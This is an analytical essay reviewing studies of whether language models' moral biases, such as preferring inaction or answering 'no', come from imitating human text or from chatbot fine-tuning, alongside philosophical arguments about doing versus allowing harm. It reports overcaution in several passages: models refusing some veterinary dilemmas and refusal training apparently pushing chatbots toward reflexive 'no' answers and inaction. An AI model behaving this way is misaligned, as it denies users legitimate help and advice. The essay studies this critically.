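Part of the gap could have other explanations. Training text is full of misspellings, so a model may have learned to read "shave" as "shame" when the rest of the sentence suggests it, despite the warning. That would be more a failure to follow the instructions than a failure of moral judgment. Misreading can't explain the result with the prisoners, since "rightfully convicted" is an ordinary phrase with an obvious meaning.

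Some of the rewritten scenarios are also so odd that people may not have known how to rate them. On average, people gave exactly 0 to somebody who shields their money from falling debris with their body, and 0.04 to somebody who "laid off" a squad of surrendering troops. Individual ratings of both varied widely. People's ratings may therefore have changed partly because those who were unsure moved toward the middle of the scale. A model that didn't do the same would look less sensitive to meaning than it was.

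The models are old by current standards, and none of them has a built-in reasoning mode. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that larger models confuse opposites less often. Their results are strong evidence about how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini produced moral ratings, but newer models may well distinguish cases involving a mosquito from cases involving a neighbour.

### Have models memorised the famous dilemmas?

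Schröder and colleagues argue that models match people on the original scenarios because the training data contains those scenarios or similar ones. The drop in agreement after rewriting fits that explanation, but they did not search the training data for the scenarios. High agreement was also easy to achieve because most of the originals are plainly good or plainly bad. Any competent judge would rate rescuing a kitten above eating a pizza off a corpse. A model could have matched people on these items by memory, imitation or reasoning.

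Schröder and colleagues point to a similar pattern in tests of whether models understand other people's beliefs. Models had performed about as well as nine-year-old children on standard puzzles about what someone thinks is inside a container. When other researchers made the container transparent, so the person could see inside, models failed to account for the change and gave absurd answers. A system that recognised a well-known puzzle and supplied the usual solution would behave the same way.

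A model's answers can depend on how familiar the format is, as well as how familiar the story is. In Oh and Demberg's easy cases, Llama 3.1 70B was right 98% of the time when option A came before option B, but only 79% of the time when B came first. Oh and Demberg speculate that the B-first order was rare or absent in the model's training data.

Chu and colleagues wrote their new crash story to rule out memorised answers. If memory explained the blame bias, the bias should have been weaker in the new story than in a published one they had used earlier, about a semi-automated car. Instead, GPT-4's gap between machine and human driver rose from 0.71 points in the published story to 2.92 in the new one, and GPT-3.5 showed a bias it hadn't shown before. People's gap rose too, from 0.50 points to 1.49. The models can't have copied human ratings of a crash that nobody had yet rated, but they could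 have learned a general attitude to driverless cars and applied it.

Research on gambling gives more direct evidence that models will copy people. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) gave ChatGPT reports of human experiments on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. ChatGPT weighted losses only about 10% more heavily than gains without a report, but when it was given one, its choices followed whatever bias the report described. It accepted 51% more lotteries after one report than after another. The effect shrank but did not disappear when copying people meant losing money on average.

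A report on the choices of fewer than 50 people influenced ChatGPT about as much as one on more than 10,000. Someone who treated other people's choices as evidence about how to choose would give the larger study more weight, so this looks more like copying than reasoning. The researchers put the human results in the prompt, so the experiment shows that a model will follow people's choices when it reads about them. It doesn't show that the model acquired its moral biases that way in training.

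## Do the biases come from human text or from chatbot fine-tuning?

In the one model family where researchers have looked for these biases at different stages of training, both appear with chatbot fine-tuning. Research on other cognitive biases suggests that those come from pretraining, when a base model learns to predict text. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a base model can show almost no bias and still influence which biases emerge when developers fine-tune it.

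### Three versions of Llama 3.1

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot Meta made from it, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases, while the base model and Centaur did not. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably arise when developers fine-tune models as chatbots.

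This is evidence against the idea that models copied omission bias from human text. If they had, the base model should show the bias, because it was trained only on human text.

Centaur adds to the problem for the imitation hypothesis. Its developers fine-tuned it too, so not every kind of fine-tuning produces the biases. They also trained it to reproduce human choices, which is what a chatbot does if the imitation hypothesis is right. A perfect imitator would have shown the same modest omission bias as the people in Study 1. Training directly on human behaviour did not give Centaur anything like the chatbot's strong bias.

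A model can also show no bias because it doesn't understand the questions. A base model hasn't been trained to answer questions, and if it picked "yes" or "no" at random, its scores for both biases would be zero. Its result therefore means little unless its answers varied sensibly from one dilemma to another. Centaur is less likely to have answered at random, because it closely matched people's ratings of familiar moral scenarios in the experiment by Schröder and colleagues. But it did much worse on their reworded scenarios, and *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* questions whether the model's successful predictions reflect the tasks at all. If they don't, Centaur is a poor guide to how a good imitator of people would answer moral dilemmas.

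Meta's base model and chatbot share their pretraining, so the difference between them must come from what Meta did afterwards or from how researchers have to question each one. The comparison can't show which part of the fine-tuning was responsible, because Meta combined example answers, human ratings and safety training. It also can't show that the same thing happened at OpenAI or Anthropic, which haven't released the base models behind GPT-4o and Claude. Developers' methods may well matter, since Gemini 2.0 Flash, also a fine-tuned chatbot, leaned towards action in OMIT.

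In other model families, fine-tuning does make models less like people in general. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Cheung and Maier, compared base models with their fine-tuned versions in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The researchers used responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments and calculated the probability that each model gave to the answer a person had chosen.

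The base model predicted people better than its fine-tuned version in almost every direct comparison. The average loss from fine-tuning was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. In the Qwen family, the loss for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Centaur, by contrast, predicted people 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model on tasks outside its training data. The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning, so these results are only indirect evidence about moral dilemmas.

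### Evidence for pretraining

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, traced 32 cognitive biases mainly to pretraining. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the set of example instructions and answers that developers had used to fine-tune each one. They then fine-tuned each model on both sets. To allow for chance, they trained every combination three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples.

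If the biases come from the fine-tuning data, models fine-tuned on the same examples should have similar biases. If they come from pretraining, models built on the same base model should have similar biases.

The researchers scored each bias from −1 to 1 by comparing a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version designed to trigger the bias. A positive score means the model shifted in the direction people usually do, and a negative score means it shifted the other way. They then grouped the models in different ways and calculated a silhouette score, which measures how much more closely a model resembles its own group than the other. A score near 0 means the grouping explains almost nothing, and a score of 1 means the groups are perfectly distinct.

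| Models grouped by | Silhouette score, using one score per bias | Silhouette score, using separate scores for scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Chance | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The base model mattered more than the fine-tuning data on both measures. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. But both effects were small. When models were compared using one score per bias, those built on different bases were on average only about 12% further apart than those built on the same base. For fine-tuning data, the difference was about 4%.

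The base models' scores help reconcile this result with Study 4. The table shows three biases before and after the original fine-tuning. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes, and belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable.

| Bias | OLMo, before → after | T5, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → −0.13 | 0.09 → 0.17 |
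| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 → −0.32 | −0.03 → 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.03 → 0.39 |

Only one of the six scores differed significantly from zero before fine-tuning, but all six did afterwards. Like the Llama base model in Study 4, these base models looked almost unbiased. Yet when the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data, most OLMo models kept their negative scores on the first two biases and most T5 models kept their positive ones. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out. Llama's base model could have a latent omission bias.

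That would preserve only part of the claim that the bias came from human text. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in training text, so an effect of the base model may not be an effect of the text. Both models learned from human writing, yet on valid arguments T5 acquired a strong human-like bias and OLMo acquired the opposite one. If they had simply copied people, both should have moved in the same direction.

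The study did not test moral biases either. Thirty of its 32 biases come from a benchmark by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, which contains 30,000 tests of everyday and professional decisions. One scenario casts the model as a quality assurance manager in the semiconductor industry. The bias in the benchmark most similar to omission bias is status quo bias. Itzhak and colleagues also swapped only example answers, so they didn't test the effect of human ratings, which many chatbot developers also use.

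Their repeated training runs are a reason for some caution about Study 4. Changing only the random seed sometimes raised a bias score from near zero to a much higher value, so a single chatbot could acquire an unusually strong bias by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain the main result, because Cheung and colleagues found omission bias in four chatbots from three companies.

### What could fine-tuning have taught the models?

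Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training the model on what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. That could mean that developers trained it to avoid harm, that people rated cautious answers highly, or both.

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. Many moral dilemmas resemble these requests because they ask whether to kill, lie or break a rule. A model trained heavily to refuse might answer "no" without considering what will happen if nobody acts. That would explain both biases, since dangerous requests usually ask for an action and "no" is a natural way to refuse. Refusals do extend to moral dilemmas. Huang found that two veterinary dilemmas triggered refusals in some companies' models. Dolan also reports that training models to be helpful and avoid harm might explain why they were more altruistic than people in Study 1.

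Two findings don't fit this explanation well. First, the models Cheung and colleagues tested preferred inaction whether or not acting broke a moral rule, but refusal training should mainly discourage acts that look wrong. Second, a model that has learned to refuse should still reject proposals when the answer options are letters, but Huang found no such tendency in Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 with its reasoning mode off. Its score of −0.74 for reversing the question came almost entirely from the word "no" and the position of the options. With neutral letters, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 leaned towards approving proposals, by about 0.3. Refusal training could still have taught some models to prefer the word "no", but it doesn't seem to have made these two reluctant to approve proposals.

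During fine-tuning, human raters who think that inaction is right might reward replies that agree with them. The model would still be imitating people, but those people would be its raters rather than the writers of its training text.

But raters might also prefer cautious replies because they think chatbots should be careful with other people's lives. For example, a rater who would report their own employer might still prefer a chatbot that advises a user in the same situation to wait. The model would then learn what people want from chatbots rather than what they think is right, so its preference for inaction would come from people without being a copy of their moral judgments. Researchers could test this by asking people to answer a set of dilemmas and then rate chatbots' replies to them. If people who would act themselves still give higher ratings to replies that advise against acting,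 they probably want chatbots to be cautious. Cheung and colleagues warn, in a passage quoted by 404 Media, that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

Even a mild preference among raters can produce a strong bias. In the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first turn the ratings into a numerical reward. If a fraction *q* of raters prefer reply A to reply B, the difference in reward is

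*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)]

Training then favours replies with a high reward but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. If *β* is the weight of that penalty, the best compromise between the two is

new odds of A over B = old odds × [*q*/(1 − *q*)]^(1/*β*)

Suppose a model starts with no preference, 60% of raters prefer the cautious reply, and *β* is 0.1. The odds of the cautious reply become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives it 98% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this ideal exactly, and raters judge more than caution. But the example shows how a base model without a bias could become a chatbot with a strong one, as in Study 4, even if no rater had a strong preference.

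### How a copy can exceed its original

Fine-tuning might also exaggerate a bias that the model had already learned from text. In the extreme case, the model always gives the likeliest answer, so a 60% preference for inaction becomes 100%. Such sharpening can also be milder. If *p* is the share of people who choose inaction, sharpening by a factor *k* changes the odds to

[*p*/(1 − *p*)]^*k*

Starting from 60%, a *k* of 2 gives 69%, 4 gives 84%, and 10 gives 98%. Lowering the temperature has exactly this effect on a model's probabilities. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect if it rewards a model for answering confidently and consistently.

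Under the sharpening account, the bias could still come from human text. The base model would have a mild omission bias, perhaps too weak for Study 4 to detect, and fine-tuning would strengthen it. If so, chatbots' answers should vary less than people's and should usually match the choice most people make.

Chatbots' answers vary less than people's. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave eight chatbots 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney, and ran each chatbot through the choices 60 times. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. People went against the most common human choice 17.31% of the time, while the chatbots went against their own most common choices only 0.24% to 6.19% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B was the most consistent, doing so in two of its 840 answers.

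This isn't necessarily sharpening, because a model that had worked out its own view of each case would be just as consistent.

The models' choices are therefore more informative than their consistency. They agreed with people when one patient was clearly the better candidate, but in several controversial cases, most of the models preferred the patient whom most people rejected. For example, the models gave more weight to a patient's expected extra years of life, while people gave more weight to time already spent waiting. Some models based their choice on a single factor. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, even if that patient drank heavily and had a history of cancer, whereas people sometimes chose a healthier older patient.

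Sharpening can't change which option is more popular. If more than half of people choose one patient, sharpening only increases that patient's share. The models might have sharpened the opinions of the people who wrote their training text, a different group from the experiments' participants, but they were not exaggerating the participants' judgments.

Dickerson and colleagues also trained four open models on 3,960 choices by 132 people and tested how well the models predicted other choices by the same people. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B was right 58% of the time before this training, only slightly better than guessing, and 77% of the time afterwards. If the model had already been reproducing the majority's choices, it should have scored much higher before the training.

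The study also counts against the idea that fine-tuning makes chatbots cautious about every decision. In another version of the test, people and models could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. People did so far more often than the models, which nearly always chose a patient. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) quotes Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, as suggesting that people may not "want to accept agency", that is, take responsibility for the outcome.

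Binz and colleagues tested sharpening more directly. If fine-tuning only made answers more predictable, a model's most likely answer would stay the same and should match people's choices at least as often as before. The fine-tuned models' most likely answers matched less often, so fine-tuning also changed which answers were most likely. Sharpening may still contribute, but it can't explain the whole difference between base models and chatbots.

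### Testing sharpening on the Moral Machine

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave 52 models thousands of dilemmas about self-driving cars. They measured each preference on a scale from −1 to 1. A score of 0.6 for humans over pets, for example, means that the car spared the humans about 80% of the time and the pets about 20%.

GPT-4 had many of the same preferences as people, but they were stronger. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the sharpening factor *k* that would turn the human score into GPT-4's.

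| Preference | People | GPT-4 | *k* needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | above 2.1 |
| Law-abiding people over lawbreakers | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Physically fit people over overweight people | 0.2 | −0.1 | impossible |

The first four preferences are consistent with sharpening, though apparently by different amounts. The published scores are rounded and each is an average over many dilemmas, so the differences in *k* might be smaller than they look. The last preference is inconsistent with sharpening, because GPT-4 slightly favoured overweight people.

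Other models differed more from people. Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored about −0.5 on fitness and −0.3 on social status, where people scored 0.2 and 0.3. Most GPT-4o models favoured the young less than people did, scoring 0.2 where people scored 0.5. Sharpening can't explain these differences, because it can't reverse or weaken a preference.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto suggest that models pick up principles such as protecting vulnerable people and apply them too rigidly. That might explain why some models favoured people of lower status. Fine-tuning against discrimination is another possibility, and it could also explain the weaker preference for the young.

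A change in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash is even harder to trace to human opinion. One release strongly favoured passengers over pedestrians, with a score of −0.7, and the next favoured pedestrians, with a score of 0.7. Human writing about traffic accidents can't have changed that much between releases, so the reversal probably came from a change in how Google built or trained the model.

Some of these scores may reflect the labelling problem that Oh and Demberg found in an earlier Moral Machine study, since these models also had to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2". But a habit of choosing one label couldn't explain why GPT-4 scored above 0.9 both for saving larger groups and for saving humans over pets.

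### Can sharpening explain a bias that people lack?

Sharpening can't create a bias that people don't have. If people answer "no" exactly half the time, the odds of "no" are 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. A model that sharpened their answers would also answer "no" half the time.

The yes–no bias is slightly more complicated because people in Study 3 showed a gap of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no". If that gap was real and favoured "no", people said "no" about 52.3% of the time. Sharpening that percentage by a factor of about 2 would produce the smallest gap among the four models (9.8 points), and a factor of about 8 would produce the largest (33.7 points). Sharpening can't explain the models' bias if the human gap favoured "yes", because it would push the models towards "yes" when they favour "no", or if the gap was due to chance, because people would then have no bias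 to sharpen.

Sharpening also requires an existing lean in the base model, and Llama's base model showed no yes–no bias in Study 4. Researchers could check the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" for a lean too small to notice in its answers. They could then sharpen those probabilities mathematically and compare the result with the chatbot's answer to each question. If the chatbot answers "no" where its base model leaned towards "yes", fine-tuning must have added something new.

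Human ratings, by contrast, can give a model a preference that its base model lacked. People who show no bias towards "no" in their own answers might still give slightly higher ratings to chatbots that answer "no".

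## Is omission bias a mistake at all?

Some omission bias is almost certainly a mistake, but philosophers have serious arguments that part of it is justified. This weakens the case for imitation, which depends on there being no good reason for the bias. If causing harm is worse than allowing it, a model could favour inaction in certain dilemmas in response to that moral reason rather than by imitating people.

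Philosophers call this view the doing–allowing distinction. Utilitarians reject it because they judge choices only by how much well-being they produce, but most of their opponents accept it.

### The case that it is a mistake

In *Are Moral Judgments Rational?* (2025), the psychologist Jonathan Baron returns to the kind of vaccination problem that he and Ritov studied. In the 1980s, the whooping cough vaccine could cause an illness much like the one it prevented, but with a much lower probability. Many people resisted it anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the illness harms 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children and 5 in 10,000 vaccinated ones. Baron's argument then runs like this:

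1. A parent who wants to protect a child should choose the vaccine, because it halves the risk.
2. The same holds for each of the other 9,999 children.
3. An official who vaccinates all 10,000 therefore does what is best for each child.
4. It would be inconsistent to call vaccination rational for every individual but immoral for the population.

Nobody knows beforehand which five children the vaccine will harm, and it improves their odds too. This counts against the objection that the official uses those five as a means of protecting the rest.

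The argument is convincing for vaccines but harder to extend to the footbridge. The vaccine lowers every child's risk, whereas pushing a man off a bridge raises his risk of death from zero to near certainty. A utilitarian could ask people to choose before they know which of the six people in the story they will be. Each would then have a five-in-six chance of living if the man is pushed, and a one-in-six chance if he isn't. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* (Caviola and Greene, 2024) reports that this kind of exercise makes people more likely to favour the greater good, but the man on the bridge can fairly object that he already knows which of the six he is.

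Caviola and Greene also question where the intuition against pushing comes from. In one experiment, 31% of people approved of pushing the man by hand, but 59% approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. Almost nobody believes that using hands matters morally. Caviola and Greene suggest that people learn to feel bad about violent acts because they usually end badly, and that the feeling persists in the rare case where violence would save lives. They accept that psychology can't prove utilitarianism right, and that calling physical contact irrelevant is itself a value judgment.

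Their evidence counts more against the importance of physical contact than against the distinction between doing and allowing. Dropping a man through a trapdoor is still killing him rather than letting him die, and about four in ten people did not approve of that either.

Jonathan Bennett attacked the distinction directly. Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, points out that phrases such as "kill" and "let die" already contain moral judgments. Whether someone killed a houseplant by not watering it depends largely on whether watering it was that person's job. Bennett looks for a neutral way to draw the line, using three stories about a vehicle on a slope above a cliff:

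- John pushes the vehicle and starts it rolling.
- The vehicle is already rolling, and John kicks away a rock that would have stopped it.
- The vehicle is already rolling, and John does not put a nearby rock in its path.

For each story, Bennett looks for the least informative fact about John's conduct that, given the circumstances, guarantees the crash. When John pushes the vehicle or kicks the rock, that fact is something he did. When he leaves the rock where it is, the fact is only that he did not move it, which would also be true if he had done almost anything else.

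Under Bennett's test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains it, a person's conduct counts as doing harm if most of the ways they could have behaved would have avoided the harm, and as allowing it if most would have led to it. It is hard to see why the number of alternatives should matter morally. Bennett suggests that killing usually seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid, and that neither is worse when both are equally easy to avoid.

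An example from Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, suggests that Bennett misplaced the line between killing and letting die. If Henry stays perfectly still, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Nearly everything else Henry could do would save Bill, so Bennett's test classes staying still with killing, but most people would say that Henry lets Bill die. Bennett may therefore have shown only that his own version of the distinction has no moral weight.

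Peter Singer's argument for famine relief shows the objection's practical consequences. He holds that people should prevent serious harm whenever they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. On that principle, someone who buys luxuries while children starve can't excuse themselves by saying they merely let it happen.

### The case for the distinction

Foot, in *Killing and Letting Die*, replies that hardly anyone thinks buying a winter coat instead of donating the money is as bad as murdering someone to pay for the coat. Foot's main argument compares two rescues. In one, a driver is hurrying to save five people from the tide and hears that somebody elsewhere also needs help. The driver may leave that person to die, because the five would die if the driver stopped to help. In the other, a man is stuck on the narrow road ahead. He is otherwise in no danger, but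 the driver can reach the five in time only by running him over. Both drivers choose between one death and five, yet most people think the second driver must stop.

Foot explains the difference by saying that people have a right not to be interfered with, and sometimes a right to be helped. Interfering with someone usually takes more justification than withholding help. The needs of the five can therefore override one person's claim to be rescued without overriding another person's right not to be run over.

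This also answers a famous example by James Rachels. One man drowns his young cousin in the bath, while another finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Rachels thinks the two men behave equally badly, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Foot can agree about the two men, because nothing overrides the duty to help or the duty not to harm, so each man violates a serious duty. The distinction matters when circumstances override only the duty to help, as they do for the driver.

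Foot's argument depends on readers sharing these verdicts. Quinn offers a deeper reason for them. If morality let others kill a man whenever they would gain more than he would lose, that comparison alone would settle whether they may kill him, and his refusal would never make a difference. In Quinn's view, his body would then belong to the community and not to him. For it to be his, his refusal must sometimes outweigh the greater needs of others.

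Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this shows only that some rights need priority, not why they should be rights against harm rather than, say, rights over the upper half of the body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fiona Woollard uses the idea of imposition to supply the missing reason. Someone who does harm intrudes on what belongs to the victim, while a duty to prevent harm makes demands on what belongs to the helper. For people's bodies to be their own, morality has to protect people from both kinds of imposition, by forbidding others to harm them and by sometimes permitting them not to help.

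Some critics explain these intuitions as a framing effect like the one in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, in which losses seem worse than missed gains. Frances Kamm responds with the case of a driver who is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before a plague of snakes reaches their town, when a healthy man blocks the road. All six could lose lives they now have, but running him over still seems wrong.

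### How a sound distinction would change the evidence

The earlier invented example gave omission bias an 80% chance of appearing under imitation and a 10% chance under derivation. If good arguments for the distinction between acts and omissions raise the 10% to 50%, finding the bias multiplies the odds of imitation by 1.6 instead of 8. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely would end up about 62% confident in imitation instead of 89%.

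The distinction doesn't have to be true to have this effect. Careful philosophers accept it, so a model that reasoned carefully might accept it too, even if they are all wrong. But a model that followed Foot's reasoning would have to start from the same judgments about the two drivers, and it could have taken those from people. It would then be deriving its judgment about a new dilemma from copied premises. Quinn's argument depends less on judgments about particular cases, though it still relies on the premise that people's bodies are their own.

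### How far does the distinction reach?

The distinction can sometimes justify inaction in both of two paired frames. Kamm describes a trolley problem with five people on each track. She thinks a bystander clearly must not turn the trolley, although either choice would be permissible if only the number of deaths mattered. The same holds if the trolley starts on the other track, so a bystander who does nothing both times is following a principle, even though different people die each time.

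Omission bias is harder to defend in the case of the injured deer in OMIT. If death would be worse for the deer than living on, the distinction between doing and allowing harm explains why you shouldn't have your friend kill it, but not why you should let the friend go ahead when a word from you would prevent it. Allowing harm may be easier to justify than doing it, but it still needs a justification. If a quick death would be better for the deer, putting it down is a kindness, and a principle about harm gives no reason against it. Either way, saying "no" in both frames requires some other reason, such as respect for the friend's judgment.

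In the scenario, your own car hit the deer, so leaving it to suffer means letting your earlier action do further harm. Jason Hanna's work on a related case suggests that this matters. Someone who has poisoned a teapot seems to have a duty to warn the person about to drink from it, even if that means failing to save five others from drowning. An accident is less blameworthy than a poisoning, but the driver is still not a mere bystander.

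Lee and colleagues say that their measure doesn't imply that action or inaction is morally better. Their example of what concerns them is a model that recommends letting an operation go ahead if it is already scheduled, but wouldn't recommend arranging it if it weren't. The distinction between doing and allowing does little to justify this difference, because in both cases the same patient bears the risks, receives the benefits, and can consent or refuse.

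The distinction also doesn't explain why models nearly always chose to help when helping required no action, but only about half the time when it required action. Jeff McMahan describes someone whose accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give 10% of their income to save people in a poor village. The person phones to stop the payment. Phoning is an action, but McMahan counts it as allowing harm, because the person is withdrawing their own aid before it has taken effect. Leaving a job that helps people is similar, since the help depends on the worker's continued effort. If so, both leaving the job and never taking it would count as allowing harm, and a model that treats them differently must be responding to something else. People may have come to rely on the worker, which is a reason to stay, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

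When one of two options has to happen, no moral principle can justify a choice that depends on whether "yes" or "no" is the word for that option.

Baron's account of why people avoid acting gives a reason to doubt that models and people have the same bias. Baron considers the term "omission bias" misleading. People have some preference for whatever will happen by default, but it plays only a minor part in their reluctance to vaccinate. Rules against particular acts and a focus on direct causes matter more. In an experiment by Royzman and Baron, a missile is heading for an airliner. A commander can move a small plane into the missile's path, or tell the airliner to turn, in which case the missile will hit a small plane behind it. Participants strongly preferred doing nothing to moving the small plane, but only weakly preferred it to turning the airliner. They were responding to how directly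 the commander would cause the harm, not just to whether the commander acted.

People also tend to give the consequences of action more weight than those of inaction, which can make them favour action when both options bring gains. The models leaned towards inaction even in questions about helping, which looks more like a simple preference for the default. If so, they share only a small part of the human tendency.

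### Other reasons for doing nothing

Uncertainty can be a good reason to wait. Suppose an irreversible act has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If an adviser can learn the facts by waiting, at a cost of 1 unit, the value of waiting is

0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5

because the act will go ahead only if it will do good. But this is a defence of delay, which sometimes requires action. When something irreversible will happen by default, the way to gain time is to stop it. A cautious adviser would say "no" to having the deer put down now and "yes" to stopping the friend until somebody had examined its injuries. OMIT counts that pair of answers as consistent.

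Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, people should be as passive as possible, because the distant future is uncertain and almost anything they do might contribute to unforeseeable harm. Unforeseeable benefits are just as likely, but Mogensen and MacAskill hold that these don't cancel the problem, because doing good has no special moral significance to match that of doing harm (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). Charlotte Unruh responds by connecting the distinction between doing and allowing harm to the risks that an action creates in advance. A defender of the distinction could then say that ordinary actions need no special justification if they raise nobody's risk beforehand, and could also accept Baron's conclusion about vaccines, which lower everyone's risk.

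An adviser may also have reason to distrust its own calculations. John Stuart Mill argued for keeping certain rules even when breaking them seems likely to do more good. Baron applies this to someone being recruited by a terrorist cell. The recruit may calculate that an attack would prevent more deaths than it caused, but nearly all terrorists have thought so, and most were wrong. A chatbot has similar reason to be cautious, because it often hears only one side of a story and can't check the facts. That would justify advising against drastic acts, but not against leaving a meeting to help a roommate.

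Few people seem to hold their own rules for Mill's reason. Baron and Leshner asked participants about acts such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest. In 38% of cases, participants said they couldn't imagine any situation in which the act was acceptable. They said in only 9% of cases that justified exceptions exist but people can't recognise them.

Responsibility is another reason to treat action and inaction differently. Baron observes that duties to act usually come with a role, such as a doctor's duty to try to save a patient. Nobody could have a duty to save every life at risk, but everyone can follow a rule against killing, so it is reasonable to have more rules against acting than rules requiring action. This argument doesn't justify favouring inaction where no such rule applies, and the models Cheung and colleagues tested were biased towards inaction in those cases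 too.

Kamm argues that the reasons based on a victim's moral status apply whether a person or a machine does the harm, but that the reasons based on the agent's personal point of view might not apply to a machine without experiences. A chatbot could still consider point-of-view reasons when advising a person, because the person has a point of view.

### Would a less biased model make better decisions?

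Vittoria Dentella, Marco Marelli and Luca Rinaldi argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that correcting a bias requires deciding what the correct answer should be. They imagine a self-driving car heading for three pedestrians that could turn and hit one instead. Neither a bias towards inaction, which keeps the car on course, nor a rule that makes it turn is neutral.

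The argument applies well to omission bias. Developers could reduce this bias by making a model act more often, but that might create a bias towards action, as Lee and colleagues warn. A model that always minimised deaths would have no preference for inaction, but Foot would say it was wrong to run over the man on the road.

Dentella and colleagues extend the argument to biases that only models have shown, including the yes–no bias. The argument is weaker there, because people with almost any values would want a model to answer two opposite questions consistently. They still have a point, because a model that says "no" to both questions can become consistent only by changing one answer, and somebody's values will influence which.

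### Ranking the biases as evidence

A bias is good evidence of imitation if it is clearly an error and people make the same error. Framing effects on identical outcomes fit this description best. In a study by McCaffery and Baron, couples earning $25,000 paid $3,000 in tax if they had two children and $4,000 if they had none. Couples earning $100,000 paid $30,000 with two children and $33,000 with none. When the researchers described the difference as a surcharge on childless couples, most participants thought it too high for the poorer couple and too low for the richer one. When the researchers described it as a bonus for parents, participants gave the opposite judgments. These judgments are inconsistent under any theory of fairness, because the same $1,000 difference can't be both too large and too small.

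The table starts with the clearest errors.

| Bias | Is it an error? | Do people share it? | Value as evidence of imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes with option labels or punctuation | Yes | Apparently not | Almost none |
| Answer changes with "yes" and "no" | Yes, if one option has to happen | No clear sign of it | Almost none |
| Answer changes when the same outcome sounds like a gain or a loss | Yes | Yes | High, if the problem is unfamiliar |
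| Preferring inaction when it puts everyone at greater risk | Very probably | Yes, in vaccination studies | Fairly high |
| Helping mainly when it requires no action | Probably | Not on the questions the models answered | Low |
| Choosing inaction in both paired frames | Probably, unless each action would harm somebody | Sometimes | Moderate |
| Preferring existing policies | Depends on the cost of change | Yes | Low to moderate |
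| Refusing to harm one person to save several | Disputed | Yes, in many cases | Low |

The clearest errors are poor evidence of imitation because people don't seem to make them, and they look more like by-products of training or of the answer format. People do often refuse to harm one person to save several, but a model could have reached the same verdict by Foot's or Quinn's reasoning. The preference for inaction in paired frames falls between these two cases, and its value as evidence depends on the dilemmas. A model that does nothing in both of Kamm's trolley cases may be following a principle, but one that changes its advice about an operation because of the schedule probably isn't.

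## Can a model with copied biases still reason about morality?

A model with copied biases can in principle still reason about morality, because a mind can take one judgment from other people and work out the next for itself. It is harder to establish whether today's models work out their verdicts. They are good at naming the considerations that matter in a dilemma, but less reliable at basing their answers on them.

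### How people learn morality

Children learn much of their morality from parents, friends and teachers long before they can defend it. As adults they show omission bias and framing effects, but we don't conclude from this that they can't reason about right and wrong. Suppose a girl's parents teach her not to lie, and she later decides that it is fine to deceive her brother about his surprise party. Although she copied the rule from her parents, she worked out the exception herself by thinking about what the rule is for.

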